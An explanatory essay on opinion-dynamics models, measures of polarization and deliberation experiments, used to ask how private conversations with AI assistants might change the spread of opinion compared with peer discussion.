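# How private dialogues with AI assistants and discussion among peers change the spread of opinion

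## Two kinds of influence, and how a change in opinion is measured

Opinion dynamics is the study of how opinions in a population change as people influence one another. Researchers represent each person's view as a number, choose a rule for how contact with other views changes that number, and work out how opinions across the whole population change over time under that rule. The people in these models are usually friends, committee members, voters or social media users, and they influence each other. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a different kind of influence because very many people consult the same system, each in a private dialogue that no other user sees.

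OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. The figure was about 400 million in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late*, and by the summer of 2026 roughly one in eight people online opened ChatGPT in a given week. The number of distinct people is probably lower than 1.2 billion. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026), a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers and academics counted accounts and, for logged-out visitors, browser cookies, so one person with two accounts or two devices could be counted twice. The figure also excludes users of other assistants and covers every kind of use, including debugging code and planning dinner. Only some of those conversations touch on questions people disagree about.

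### One question, two arrangements

Suppose a town council proposes to close the main shopping street to cars. Four neighbours rate the plan 1, 3, 7 and 9 on a scale from 0 (firmly against) to 10 (firmly in favour), where 5 is neutral. The European Social Survey uses an eleven-point scale like this for attitudes. The neighbours could then spend an evening arguing about the plan together, or each could stay at home and ask the same AI assistant whether the closure is a good idea.

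Round the table, each neighbour can persuade the other three and be persuaded by them. This is peer discussion, and deliberation is its structured form, with an agenda and usually a moderator. At home, influence runs only from the assistant to each neighbour, and the neighbours don't influence one another.

The two settings also differ in who sees whose opinion. At the table, all four learn where the others stand, and each knows the others are listening. *Opinion dynamics*, a review of the field by Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the opinion a person holds privately from the one they express. Pressure to conform can make the expressed view milder than the private one, bargaining can make it more extreme, and people may suppress a view in public, a process known as the spiral of silence. These pressures should be weaker when each neighbour talks to an assistant alone.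 But the neighbour at 1 then never learns that half the group is at 7 or above, and all four could come to agree without knowing it.

Peers and assistants also differ in whether a conversation has a lasting effect on their own opinions. A neighbour who hears a good point about deliveries to the shops may still accept it the next morning and repeat it to someone else. An assistant may concede the same point to a user, but the concession ordinarily doesn't carry over to the next user unless the developer later trains on the conversations. The assistant's response function, which describes how its stance varies with the user's opinion, needs a separate model. Older models already include similar sources. Starnini and colleagues describe agents who never change their opinion, and constant signals that represent a charismatic leader or the media. An assistant differs from a newspaper, however,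 because it writes a new answer for each user instead of giving them all the same text.

### Three rules for how opinions move

Write xᵢ(t) for the opinion of person i at step t. The simplest rule, which bears the name of the statistician Morris DeGroot, is that each person's next opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

xᵢ(t+1) = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight that person i puts on person j, and each person's weights add up to 1. If each of the four neighbours puts half the weight on their own current view and half on the group average of 5, the neighbour at 1 moves to 3, the one at 3 to 4, the one at 7 to 6 and the one at 9 to 7. After a second step they are at 4, 4.5, 5.5 and 6. Each person's distance from the average halves at every step, so the group approaches consensus, a state in which opinions lie close together at any point on the scale.

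People can reach consensus away from the average of their starting opinions. Suppose two people start at 2 and 8. The person at 2 gives half the weight to the other's view, and the person at 8 gives only a tenth. After one step they are at 5 and 7.4, after two they are at 6.2 and 7.16, and they eventually converge on 7. If the person at 8 gave the other's view no weight, that person would never move and both would end at 8. DeGroot averaging produces consensus if chains of influence connect everyone to everyone else and people keep some weight on their own view. Real towns go on disagreeing for decades, so the rule must leave something out.

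Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen added the pull of a person's starting point:

xᵢ(t+1) = λ xᵢ(0) + (1 − λ) Σⱼ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

Anchoring, written λ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a person keeps on their own initial opinion. At λ = 0 the rule is DeGroot's, and at λ = 1 nobody moves. With λ = 0.5 and the same weights as before, the neighbours go from 1, 3, 7 and 9 to 2, 3.5, 6.5 and 8, and then to about 2.25, 3.63, 6.38 and 7.75. Almost all the movement is over by then, and they settle at two thirds of their original distances from the average, however long they talk. If each of them gave equal weight to everyone's current opinion, including their own, the distances would settle at λ times their starting size.

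Under bounded confidence, each person averages over the opinions within a distance ε of their own and ignores the rest. In Rainer Hegselmann and Ulrich Krause's version, each person takes in all the opinions inside the bound at once, while in the version by Guillaume Deffuant, Gérard Weisbuch and colleagues, people meet in pairs. With ε = 3, the neighbours at 1 and 3 listen to each other, as do those at 7 and 9, but nobody listens across the gap of 4 in the middle. If each again puts half the weight on their own view and half on the average of the opinions inside the bound, the opinions move to 1.5, 2.5, 7.5 and 8.5, then to 1.75, 2.25, 7.75 and 8.25, and end as two camps at 2 and 8. A slightly larger bound, ε = 4, is just enough for the two middle neighbours to listen to each other, and all four end up at 5 instead of splitting.

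| Rule | Start | After step 1 | After step 2 | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeGroot | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 3, 4, 6, 7 | 4, 4.5, 5.5, 6 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Friedkin–Johnsen, λ = 0.5 | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 2, 3.5, 6.5, 8 | 2.25, 3.63, 6.38, 7.75 | 2.33, 3.67, 6.33, 7.67 |
| Bounded confidence, ε = 3 | 1, 3, 7, 9 | 1.5, 2.5, 7.5, 8.5 | 1.75, 2.25, 7.75, 8.25 | 2, 2, 8, 8 |

All these numbers come from models in which everyone updates at the same moment. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, warn that the choice between simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating can change the outcome significantly. They also separate continuous models like these three from discrete ones, where an opinion is either yes or no. In the best-known discrete model, the voter model, each person copies a randomly chosen contact. The distinction matters if the town holds a referendum, because a move from 4.9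 to 5.1 is small on the scale but may change a vote.

Averaging also cannot make anyone more extreme than the most extreme person was at the start. This holds under any of the three rules, because an average always lies between the smallest and the largest of the numbers averaged. Starnini and colleagues contrast ordinary assimilation, in which a person moves towards the message, with two mechanisms that can produce more extreme opinions. In distancing, the person moves away from the message. In directional updating, a message on one side of neutral pushes everyone further to that side. Suppose the neighbour at 3 hears a mild objection to the closure, a message at 4. Assimilation would move this neighbour up towards 4. Distancing would move the neighbour down, and so would directional updating, because the objection is one more reason against the plan. An experimenter who sees the neighbour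 go from 3 to 2.5 therefore cannot tell from that single move whether distancing or directional updating caused it.

### Measures of an opinion distribution

An opinion distribution is how a population's opinions fall along the scale. Its centre, spread and shape each need a separate measure.

The mean gives the centre of opinion, and the standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. It is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean. Doubling it and dividing by the length of the scale gives a score from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when half the population is at each end. Opinions spread evenly along a continuous scale score 0.577, which Starnini and colleagues suggest as a dividing line between consensus and polarization. Another measure is the average distance between the opinions of two people drawn at random. It requires a way to measure the distance between opinions,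 but not an average opinion, so it also works for written statements.

The share at the extremes is the percentage of people at or near the ends of the scale, say 0–1 or 9–10. A related measure is the average distance from the neutral point. Neither measure distinguishes a town that agrees on one extreme view from a town split between the two extremes.

Bimodality, or two-peakedness, describes the shape of the distribution. A common index of it is Sarle's bimodality coefficient, (s² + 1)/k, where s is the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and k is the kurtosis (how heavy its tails are relative to its spread). The coefficient is about 0.33 for a bell curve, 0.56 for an even spread and 1 when everyone holds one of two positions, but it can also be high for a strongly lopsided distribution with a single peak. The economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray developed a different index, originally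 for incomes. It adds up the distances between people and gives extra weight, set by a parameter α, to people who share a position with many others. When α = 0, there is no extra weight, and the index is proportional to the average distance between two people.

The neighbours' evening shows how far these measures can disagree.

| Measure | Start: 1, 3, 7, 9 | DeGroot, after two steps | Friedkin–Johnsen, settled | Bounded confidence, settled |
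|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Standard deviation | 3.16 | 0.79 | 2.11 | 3.00 |
| Average distance between two people (rescaled, 0–1) | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Share at the extremes | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average distance from neutral | 3.0 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Bimodality coefficient | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Esteban–Ray index, α = 1 | 0.35 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

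Between the start and the two camps at 2 and 8, the standard deviation falls a little and the extremes empty, which looks like mild convergence. The average distance from neutral does not change. Yet the bimodality coefficient reaches its maximum and the Esteban–Ray index nearly doubles, because four people with four opinions have become two blocs. Most people would call that polarization, meaning opinions moving apart into opposed camps, although only the neighbours at 3 and 7 moved outwards, by one point each. The bimodality coefficient is also misleading, because it depends on the shape of the distribution and not its scale. It stays at 0.74 while DeGroot averaging brings the neighbours almost together.

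The literature has no agreed solution to this problem. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, a simulation of debating AI agents, treat consensus, polarization into two clusters and fragmentation into more than two as mutually exclusive states. That works for the end states of a simulation. For survey data, Starnini and colleagues find agreement only about the two ends of the scale, perfect consensus and an even split between the extremes, and no standard ordering of what lies between. Even consensus becomes ambiguous once people can be neutral. If 85% of a town opposes a plan and 15% supports it, the majority is larger than in a town where 80% are neutral and 10% are on each side, but the second town has much less disagreement. A study that reports a single number can therefore detect only some kinds of change.

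The four numbers do not show changes in the gap between groups, which is the difference between the average opinions of people sorted by a trait such as party, age or whether they own a shop. A distribution with one smooth peak can hide such a gap. For example, shopkeepers might average 4 and residents 6, but an analyst would see this only by plotting the groups separately.

Measuring affective polarization, or dislike between camps, requires separate questions. Survey researchers commonly ask people to rate their own side and the other side on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100 and take the difference. Someone who gives 75 to fellow supporters of the closure and 30 to its opponents scores 45. This score can rise even as opinions on the closure converge, because it depends on which side people identify with and how they feel about the other side.

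The diversity of people's reasons is also independent of their positions. Homogenization means that people come to give the same reasons, wording or errors, whether or not they agree. One way to count reasons is to adapt the effective number of parties from political science, 1/Σpₖ², where pₖ is the vote share of party k. For reasons, pₖ is the share of people whose main reason is k. If the four neighbours give four different reasons (air quality, trade, noise, access for disabled people), the effective number is 4. If three of them now talk about air quality and one about trade, it drops to 1.6, even if their positions are still 1, 3, 7 and 9. Two of the three who cite air quality may be opponents, who argue that the traffic will only move to their own road.

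### When only part of a town uses the assistant

A gap between groups can also appear simply because some people use an assistant and others do not. Suppose a share u of the town asks an assistant that conveys the same stance a to everyone, and that each user moves a fraction w of the way towards it. Beforehand, users and non-users have the same mean μ and the same variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation). A user who was at x ends at (1 − w)x + wa. The users as a group then have the mean μ + w(a − μ) and the standard deviation (1 − w)σ, while everyone else stays put. The variance of a mixed population is the average of the variances inside its groups plus the variance between the group means, so the town as a whole has the variance

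u(1 − w)²σ² + (1 − u)σ² + u(1 − u)w²(a − μ)²

The users have moved closer together, which lowers the total. They have also moved away from the non-users by w(a − μ), a gap that stays the same however many people use the assistant. This gap adds u(1 − u)w²(a − μ)² to the total, which is greatest when exactly half the town uses the assistant.

Which effect wins depends on how far the assistant's stance lies from the town's average. A little algebra shows that total variance rises when

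(a − μ)² > σ²(2 − w) / ((1 − u)w)

Suppose people in two towns use an assistant whose position is 7, and users move 30% of the way towards that position. Opinions average 4 with a standard deviation of 2 in the divided town, and 3 with a standard deviation of 1 in the like-minded town.

| Share using the assistant | Standard deviation, divided town | Standard deviation, like-minded town |
|---|---|---|
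| 0% | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% | 1.91 | 1.07 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 1.05 |
| 75% | 1.62 | 0.94 |
| 100% | 1.40 | 0.70 |

As adoption grows, the spread falls throughout in the divided town. In the like-minded town it rises first and then falls, so two surveys taken there at different stages of adoption would support opposite conclusions about the same assistant. This rise requires a large w or a very distant stance. If users move only 5% of the way, the stance must lie more than seven standard deviations from the mean to raise total variance at 25% adoption, and a scale with fixed ends is rarely wide enough for that. When movements are small, overall spread is more likely to fall slightly while a slight gap opens between users and non-users, which an analyst who looks only at the total will miss.

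The formula's assumptions may not hold in real data. Users may differ from non-users before they ever use the assistant. If they already leaned towards a, the assistant widens the gap between the groups, and if they leaned the other way, it may close it. Users may also differ from one another in how far they move. When those differences are unrelated to their starting opinions, the variance among users gains an extra Var(w)[σ² + (a − μ)²], where w in the rest of the formula now means the average fraction, and their opinions narrow less. The assistant may also convey different stances to different users, which changes the result more than either of the other two problems.

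### A person's movement and the population's spread

Experiments usually record how far each participant's opinion moved, often relative to the side on which that person began. This can show whether supporters became firmer or softened, but it does not establish how opinion changed across the population.

If two neighbours at 3 and 7 persuade each other completely and swap places, both have moved four points and crossed the neutral line, but the distribution of opinion doesn't change. On another street, everybody favours the closure, half at 6 and half at 8. After some conversations, the people at 6 move to 8.5 and those at 8 move to 9. Everyone has become more extreme in the direction they already leaned, but the gap between the two halves has shrunk from 2 points to half a point. People can also become more moderate while moving further apart, as when three supporters at 7, 8 and 9 soften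 to 5, 7 and 8.5.

The exact link between the two levels is a standard identity. If x is a person's starting opinion and Δ the change in it, then

Var(x + Δ) = Var(x) + Var(Δ) + 2 Cov(x, Δ)

The average change does not affect the spread. The covariance between starting opinion and change does, and it is negative when people who start high tend to move down and people who start low tend to move up. Spread falls only if this tendency is strong enough to outweigh the scatter in the changes, which means a covariance below −Var(Δ)/2. In the swap between 3 and 7, the two effects cancel exactly and the spread stays the same. An experiment that reports only "participants moved 0.4 points towards the assistant's stance" therefore omits the covariance needed to tell whether a population of such participants converges.

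Measurement error can make people with extreme opinions seem to moderate when they haven't. Someone who answers 9 on one day has, on average, a true opinion a little nearer the middle, and will tend to answer nearer the middle next time even if nobody has discussed the street. If the population mean is 5 and the survey question has a reliability of 0.8, the expected second answer is 8.2. These participants then seem to have moderated by 0.8 points, though the spread of answers across the population is the same on both days. A control group that answers twice without any conversation shows how much of the apparent moderation comes from measurement error.

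To compare the two arrangements, researchers first need a peer baseline. If discussion among neighbours would have left the spread of opinion unchanged, a 10% fall among assistant users is a larger fall than peers would have produced, but if discussion would have reduced the spread by 20%, it is a smaller one. Researchers then need a model of the assistant to establish which of its properties affect the distribution of opinion. Next, they can measure those properties in the answers it gives to people with different views, and separately measure how far such answers move readers' opinions. They have to scale the movement per conversation by exposure, which is how many people ask, how often, and about which questions. A developer or regulator needs all of these results to choose between assistant behaviours based on their effect on a population.

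## What discussion among people does to their opinions

People often talk to an assistant instead of a friend, and the effect the friend would have had depends on how people revise their opinions. DeGroot's model, in which people repeatedly average their opinions with those of their peers, predicts consensus. If people also stay anchored to their initial opinions, some disagreement remains. If they are influenced only by opinions close to their own, as in bounded confidence models, they can end up in separate camps.

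The outcome may also depend on how often people meet. With λ = 0.5, one evening's discussion under the Friedkin–Johnsen rule left each of the four neighbours at two thirds of their original distance from the average. Razaq and Altafini (2025), in *Wisdom of Crowds Effects under Antagonistic Interactions and Correlated Opinions*, describe a version for repeated discussions, in which each person's opinion at the end of one meeting becomes their anchor for the next. After four such evenings, the neighbours who began at 1, 3, 7 and 9 would be at about 4.2, 4.6, 5.4 and 5.8, and they would eventually agree. If they stayed anchored to their opinions from before the first evening, the later evenings would change nothing, so an experiment with a single session cannot distinguish the two cases.

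Under all of these rules, the most extreme member of a group can only keep their opinion or moderate it, but in real groups that member sometimes becomes more extreme.

### Groups that already lean one way

Psychologists call it group polarization when members of a group talk and then move further in the direction they already leaned. The name is confusing because a single group that does this moves toward consensus at an extreme. Two such groups move apart only if they lean in opposite directions.

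*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes an experiment with 63 Colorado citizens, in groups from either Boulder, a mostly liberal city, or Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Each group discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Afterwards the liberals were more liberal on all three issues, the conservatives were more conservative, and opinions within the groups were more alike.

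When discussion brings the members of each group closer together but moves the groups' averages further apart, the two changes have opposite effects on the population's spread. Suppose two equally large cities average 3 and 7 on a 0–10 scale, each with a standard deviation of 1.5. After discussion, they average 2 and 8, and the standard deviation within each has dropped to 1. People have seen agreement grow in their own discussions, but the standard deviation of the two cities together has risen from 2.5 to 3.2.

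The sample of sixty-three people is small, and because group members influence one another, the number of independent observations is closer to the number of groups. But measurement error is unlikely to explain the result, since it tends to make people with strong views look more moderate the second time they answer.

Cass Sunstein, one of the three researchers, has proposed two causes, summarised in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021). One is that people who lean the same way mostly know arguments for the same side, so the group's pool of arguments is unbalanced. The other is social comparison, in which people adjust their views to keep up with the rest of the group.

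The first cause is enough to produce the Colorado pattern in a very simple model. Let a person's opinion be 5, plus one for every argument they know in favour of closing the street, minus one for every argument against. Four supporters know these arguments:

| Person | Arguments for | Arguments against | Opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1, 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Ben | 3, 4 | none | 7 |
| Carla | 1, 5 | none | 7 |
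| Dev | 2, 3, 6 | none | 8 |

If they share everything they know, each ends up with six arguments for and one against, which puts all four at 10. That is two points beyond the most extreme opinion any of them held at the start, although nobody has felt any pressure or dislike. Suppose Ana and Dev instead talk with two opponents. One knows arguments 1, 2 and 3 against the plan and stands at 2, while the other knows arguments 2 and 4 against it and stands at 3. Together, the four of them have four arguments on each side, so the same rule for changing one's mind puts them all at 5.

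Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment by Michael Mäs and Andreas Flache in which participants exchanged opinions, arguments or both. The exchange of arguments could explain polarization even though no participants moved away from views they disliked. Participants seemed to accept arguments more readily when they supported the side they already favoured.

### Mixed groups with a moderator and briefing papers

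In September 2019 Fishkin and colleagues gathered 526 registered voters from across the United States in Dallas for a long weekend called "America in One Room". It was a Deliberative Poll, in which a random sample of the public answers the same questionnaire before and after deliberating. A control group of 844 people answered essentially the same questions over about the same period, but did not receive the briefing papers or take part in the discussions.

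The organisers assigned participants at random to groups of about 13, which stayed together all weekend. Moderators trained to hide their own views led the groups through arguments for and against each proposal. Experts with opposing views had checked the briefing papers, and panels of competing experts answered questions the groups had agreed on. Nobody had to vote or reach a joint recommendation, and participants gave their final opinions in confidential questionnaires.

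Of the 47 policy proposals, Fishkin and colleagues classed 26 as cases of extreme partisan polarization. To qualify, a proposal needed at least 15% of each party at opposite ends of the 0–10 scale, and most party members with a position had to be on the same side as their party's extreme. These were the average ratings for five of them, before and after the weekend:

| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
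|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protection for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Fund a savings bond for every newborn | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 → 7.94 | 3.5 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

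The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 proposals. Averaged over all 26, the gap between them fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0, or 23%. The change was significant on 20 proposals relative to the control group, whose opinions barely moved. Those 20 include one on which both parties ended up in favour although the gap did not narrow significantly. The parties moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that were less polarized to begin with.

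The parties could move closer together without both becoming more moderate. On refugees, the Democrats moved further from the neutral point, while the Republicans moved more than twice as far in the same direction and crossed the neutral point. On the savings bond, both parties moved towards opposition. The weekend therefore changed the centre of opinion as well as the distance between the parties, so it would not suit a practitioner who wants to leave the centre unchanged.

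Partisans who had started at 0 or 10 drew closer on all 26 proposals. This alone is weak evidence, because people at the end of a scale can move only inwards, and measurement error would make some of them appear to do so. The movement was still significant on all 26 when compared with the control group, which is stronger evidence.

These results are party averages, but the spread of opinion also depends on disagreement within each party. In a population with equal numbers of each party, a gap g between their averages contributes g²/4 to the variance. On the refugee question, this contribution fell from 3.5 to 1.4. However, the Republicans who had all answered 10 before averaged 6.49 afterwards. They probably moved by different amounts, which would have increased disagreement within that subgroup.

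Dislike of the other party also fell. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between Democrats' ratings of their own party and of the other fell from 52 to 41 points, and the gap for Republicans fell from 47 to 31. Almost all of the change came from warmer ratings of the other party, which rose by 13 points among Democrats and 14 among Republicans. The control group's figures changed by less than one point.

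Some of the effects faded, but when Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues surveyed both groups again about a year later for *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, they still found significant differences in voting intention. One weekend can evidently have a lasting effect on behaviour, but a questionnaire completed just before people fly home overestimates the lasting change in their opinions.

### Questions with a right answer

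When opinions about a street closure converge, the result may be good or bad, and the distribution of opinion alone is not enough to tell which. With factual questions, researchers can check whether people also become more accurate as their answers become more alike. The average of many independent guesses is often closer to the truth than most of the guesses are, an effect known as the "wisdom of crowds."

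*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich, in 12 sessions of 12. Each student answered six questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006, and gave five successive estimates for each. On two questions, students learned nothing about the others' answers. On two they saw the average from the previous round, and on two they saw everyone's individual estimates. The researchers paid students for accuracy, not for agreement.

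When participants saw other people's estimates, their own answers became much less diverse, but the error of the group's average hardly changed. The true value also ended up closer to the edge of the range of estimates, and participants became more confident. Someone who consulted such a group of 12 would find them in close, confident agreement and have little warning that they could all be wrong in the same direction.

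Lorenz and colleagues use an identity that separates these changes. With errors measured as squared distances,

average individual error = error of the group's average + diversity

where diversity is the variance of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 8 and four people guess 2, 4, 9 and 13. Their average is 7, so the group's error is 1, the diversity is 18.5 and the average individual error is 19.5. If each person then halves their distance from the average twice, the guesses become 5.75, 6.25, 7.5 and 8.5. The group's error is still 1, but the average individual error has dropped to about 2.2. The truth used to lie between the two middle guesses, and now three of the four guesses are below it.

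The same arithmetic makes the Zurich result look somewhat better. If diversity falls and the group's error stays the same, individual estimates must have moved closer to the truth on average. Social influence helped the average student but made the group less useful to an outsider who wanted a range of independent estimates.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, tested whether the accuracy of a group's estimates depends on who can influence whom. They randomly assigned participants to a decentralized network, a centralized network or a control condition, and randomly assigned each person's position within the networks. In a centralized network, one or a few people reach far more of the group than the rest do. The tasks included estimating the calories in food. According to Northwestern University's *How does network structure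 influence the wisdom of crowds?*, group estimates became more accurate in the decentralized networks and less accurate in the centralized ones.

The risk in a centralized network follows from Razaq and Altafini's formula. If people's errors are independent and average out to zero, the variance of the group's final average is Σ yᵢ²σᵢ², where σᵢ² is the error variance of person i's first estimate and yᵢ is the weight of that estimate in the average. Suppose four neighbours estimate the traffic on their street, each with a typical error of 100 cars an hour. With equal weights, the group's typical error is 50. If one neighbour gets 70% of the weight and the others 10% each, it rises to 72, because the average now mostly reflects one person's error. But if that neighbour is an expert with a typical error of 40, the same shift in weight cuts the group's error from 44 to 33.

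Equal influence alone cannot explain why the decentralized groups improved, because equal weights are already the best possible when everyone is equally accurate. The better estimates must have gained more weight. Razaq and Altafini cite work in which groups perform better when accurate people are more resistant to change. If the people who know least about calories move furthest towards the others, the average improves without anyone having to identify an expert.

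The Zurich groups had no dominant member either, since everybody saw the same average or the same chart, yet their collective accuracy barely changed. So centralization cannot be the whole explanation. *Network Science of Collective Intelligence* (Centola, 2022) calls centralization the key network property behind the wisdom of crowds. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (Almaatouq et al., 2020) reanalysed four experiments with 4,002 participants in total and concluded that the effect of network structure depends on how the initial estimates are distributed.

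Two of the Zurich questions illustrate why. Most students guessed low and a few guessed extremely high, which pulled the arithmetic average far above the typical answer. For the length of the Swiss–Italian border, the median estimate was 300 km and the average was 1,959 km. A student at 300 who moved a quarter of the way towards the average would land at about 715, close to the true figure of 734. For the growth of Zurich's population in 2006, the median was 10,000 and the average was 26,773. The same quarter step would move a student at 10,000 to about 14,200, away from the true figure of 10,067. The students were clearly biased on the border question, whereas the usual statistical account of crowd wisdom, as *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* points out, assumes that individuals are unbiased.

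In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds* (2019), Becker, Porter and Centola reported on people who exchanged estimates only with members of their own party, on factual questions that tend to divide the parties. Even in these one-party groups, beliefs became more accurate and less polarized, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*. Like-minded discussion increased polarization in Colorado, but the groups there argued about values and policy, where no answer could prove anyone wrong, rather than estimating facts. Becker also cautions that his participants had a motive to be accurate, and people who want to stir up controversy may respond differently.

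Discussion can improve on an exchange of numbers. In a 2018 study, Joaquin Navajas and colleagues put general-knowledge questions to a live audience of 5,180 people, who answered alone, debated in groups of five, and then revised their own answers. The average of just four groups' agreed answers was more accurate than the average of thousands of individual ones. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether open discussion works better than only exchanging estimates. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) attributes the disagreement to the assumption that communication is either always helpful or always harmful. It treats equality of influence as one of the conditions that matter, and a five-person debate with one dominant speaker is in effect a centralized network, in which influence is unequal.

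### How people revise an opinion

The studies so far compare groups before and after contact, but other researchers have tested the updating rules directly. Friedkin and Johnsen had small groups discuss problems that involve a trade-off between risk and reward. Members recorded an opinion privately, talked, and recorded a final one. They also divided a set of chips among themselves and the others to show how much each person had influenced them. Using the chips to set its weights, the researchers' model predicted the final opinions closely, including in groups that did not reach consensus. The chips are a weakness in the design, because people who notice that they moved towards someone may give that person more chips for that reason.

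Arun Chandrasekhar, Horacio Larreguy and Juan Pablo Xandri compared DeGroot averaging with Bayesian learning, in which people work out what each message adds to what they already know. If two neighbours tell you that the shops will lose trade, and both heard it from the same shopkeeper, a Bayesian counts this as one piece of evidence, while a DeGroot learner counts it as two. In experiments with 665 villagers in India and 350 students in Mexico, participants received a private clue about which of two states was true, then guessed repeatedly while seeing their contacts' guesses. The researchers estimated that about 10% of the villagers and 50% of the students were Bayesian. The rest behaved like DeGroot learners and followed the majority around them. Simple averaging is therefore a reasonable first model of peer influence, though it fits some populations better than others. It implies that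 discussion can make people overconfident in a claim that has a single source.

Starnini and colleagues describe work by Chacoma and Zanette on numerical opinions, in which people given another person's estimate most often kept their own. Compromise was the second most common response, and adopting the other estimate was the third. The choice depended on the difference in confidence between the two people, while the distance between their opinions had little effect. This is a problem for bounded-confidence models, which assume that people are influenced only by opinions close enough to their own. Yet an experiment by Balietti and colleagues on the redistribution of wealth fits these models better, because people converged more with peers to whom they felt close. People may have more reason to discount a stranger's opinion on taxes because the stranger seems unlike them than because the opinion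 is far from their own.

There is less evidence that disagreement pushes people's opinions further apart. Takács and colleagues tested whether people move away from a message when they initially disagree with it strongly or dislike its source, and found no reliable effect. Movement towards the source was more common. Keijzer and colleagues later found weak evidence of movement away, but only when strong disagreement coincided with ideological difference. A forecast that assumes people move apart whenever they disagree would therefore overstate the harm of ordinary discussion.

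### Conditions that decide the direction

The Colorado and Dallas experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to isolate the effect of group composition. Hobolt and colleagues came closer to isolating it in a British experiment that Starnini and colleagues describe. People from a representative sample discussed immigration policy over Zoom in like-minded or politically mixed groups, with very little steering in either. Opinions became more extreme and affective polarization rose after like-minded discussion, while affective polarization fell after mixed discussion.

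A group's composition can therefore change how its members feel about the other side, even without an active moderator. It is less clear that it can also bring their opinions together, since the drop in mixed groups was in dislike. A moderator may matter more for the arguments people hear. The moderators in Dallas tried to cover both sides of every proposal, including points nobody in the group would have raised, which corrects the lopsided pool of arguments that Ana and her friends had.

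Fishkin and colleagues report that when organisers of earlier Deliberative Polls separated the parts of the process, people who only received balanced information changed their opinions little or not at all. This suggests that discussion caused most of the change in opinion in Dallas. People who expect to explain themselves to others may read a briefing more carefully, and they also hear how a policy affects someone they have met. Several Dallas participants had family or acquaintances who were in the country illegally, and their experiences became part of the discussion.

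Seeing other people's views has mixed effects. The Dallas organisers avoided any show of hands so that nobody would feel pressure to go along with the group. But in Colorado people's anonymous answers also became more extreme, so privacy is not a complete remedy. Seeing others' views can also protect people from a false impression of unanimity. In Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, a group confidently gave a wrong answer to an easy question, and one dissenter was enough to weaken the majority's influence drastically. An average hides any dissenter, which may be part of the reason why, in Zurich, the truth ended up further from the centre of the students' estimates when they saw only the average than when they saw everyone's estimates.

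### Three baselines for judging an assistant

Measuring whether an assistant narrows or widens disagreement requires a baseline. The most demanding one is moderated deliberation, a careful discussion among people who disagree. At the Dallas deliberation, the average party gap fell from 3.9 points to 3.0. Few people spend a weekend in moderated discussion, so this baseline is a standard to aim for but a poor estimate of what users would otherwise be doing.

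Discussion among like-minded people is closer to ordinary life. Fishkin and colleagues cite research showing that in everyday conversation people tend to talk with those who share their social position and political views. The Colorado and British experiments both suggest that such discussion makes opinions more extreme, but neither gives a figure that can be assumed to hold for other populations and questions.

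The effect of social media is the hardest of the three to determine. Starnini and colleagues describe an experiment in which conservatives on Twitter became more extreme after a bot showed them content from the other side. They also describe large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. One reduced people's exposure to politically like-minded sources, and another reduced the amount of reshared content. Neither change reduced polarized opinions. Those trials lasted about three months, while Meta was running special measures against misinformation. The trials also compared one version of a feed with another, so they cannot show how using social media affects opinions compared with not using it at all.

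Survey data offer a partial substitute. Starnini and colleagues cite an analysis of the European Social Survey which found that opinion distributions vary less from year to year than between countries or topics, even though individuals often change their minds. The combined effect of feeds, friends and news on the distribution over a year is usually small. It is therefore defensible to start by assuming that social media leaves the distribution unchanged, provided the practitioner also tests other assumptions.

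Suppose two camps start 3.9 points apart, and end up 3.5 points apart if they use assistant A and 4.1 points apart if they use assistant B. The figure for deliberation comes from Dallas, and the other two are assumptions.

| Baseline | Gap it would leave | Assistant A (3.5) | Assistant B (4.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderated deliberation | 3.0 | 0.5 wider | 1.1 wider |
| Social media | 3.9 | 0.4 narrower | 0.2 wider |
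| Like-minded talk | 4.4 | 0.9 narrower | 0.3 narrower |

Assistant A fails by the first standard and succeeds by the other two. Assistant B leaves the camps further apart than they started, but a town whose residents would otherwise have talked only to their allies is better off with it. Two analysts could agree on every measurement and still reach opposite verdicts if they apply different standards.

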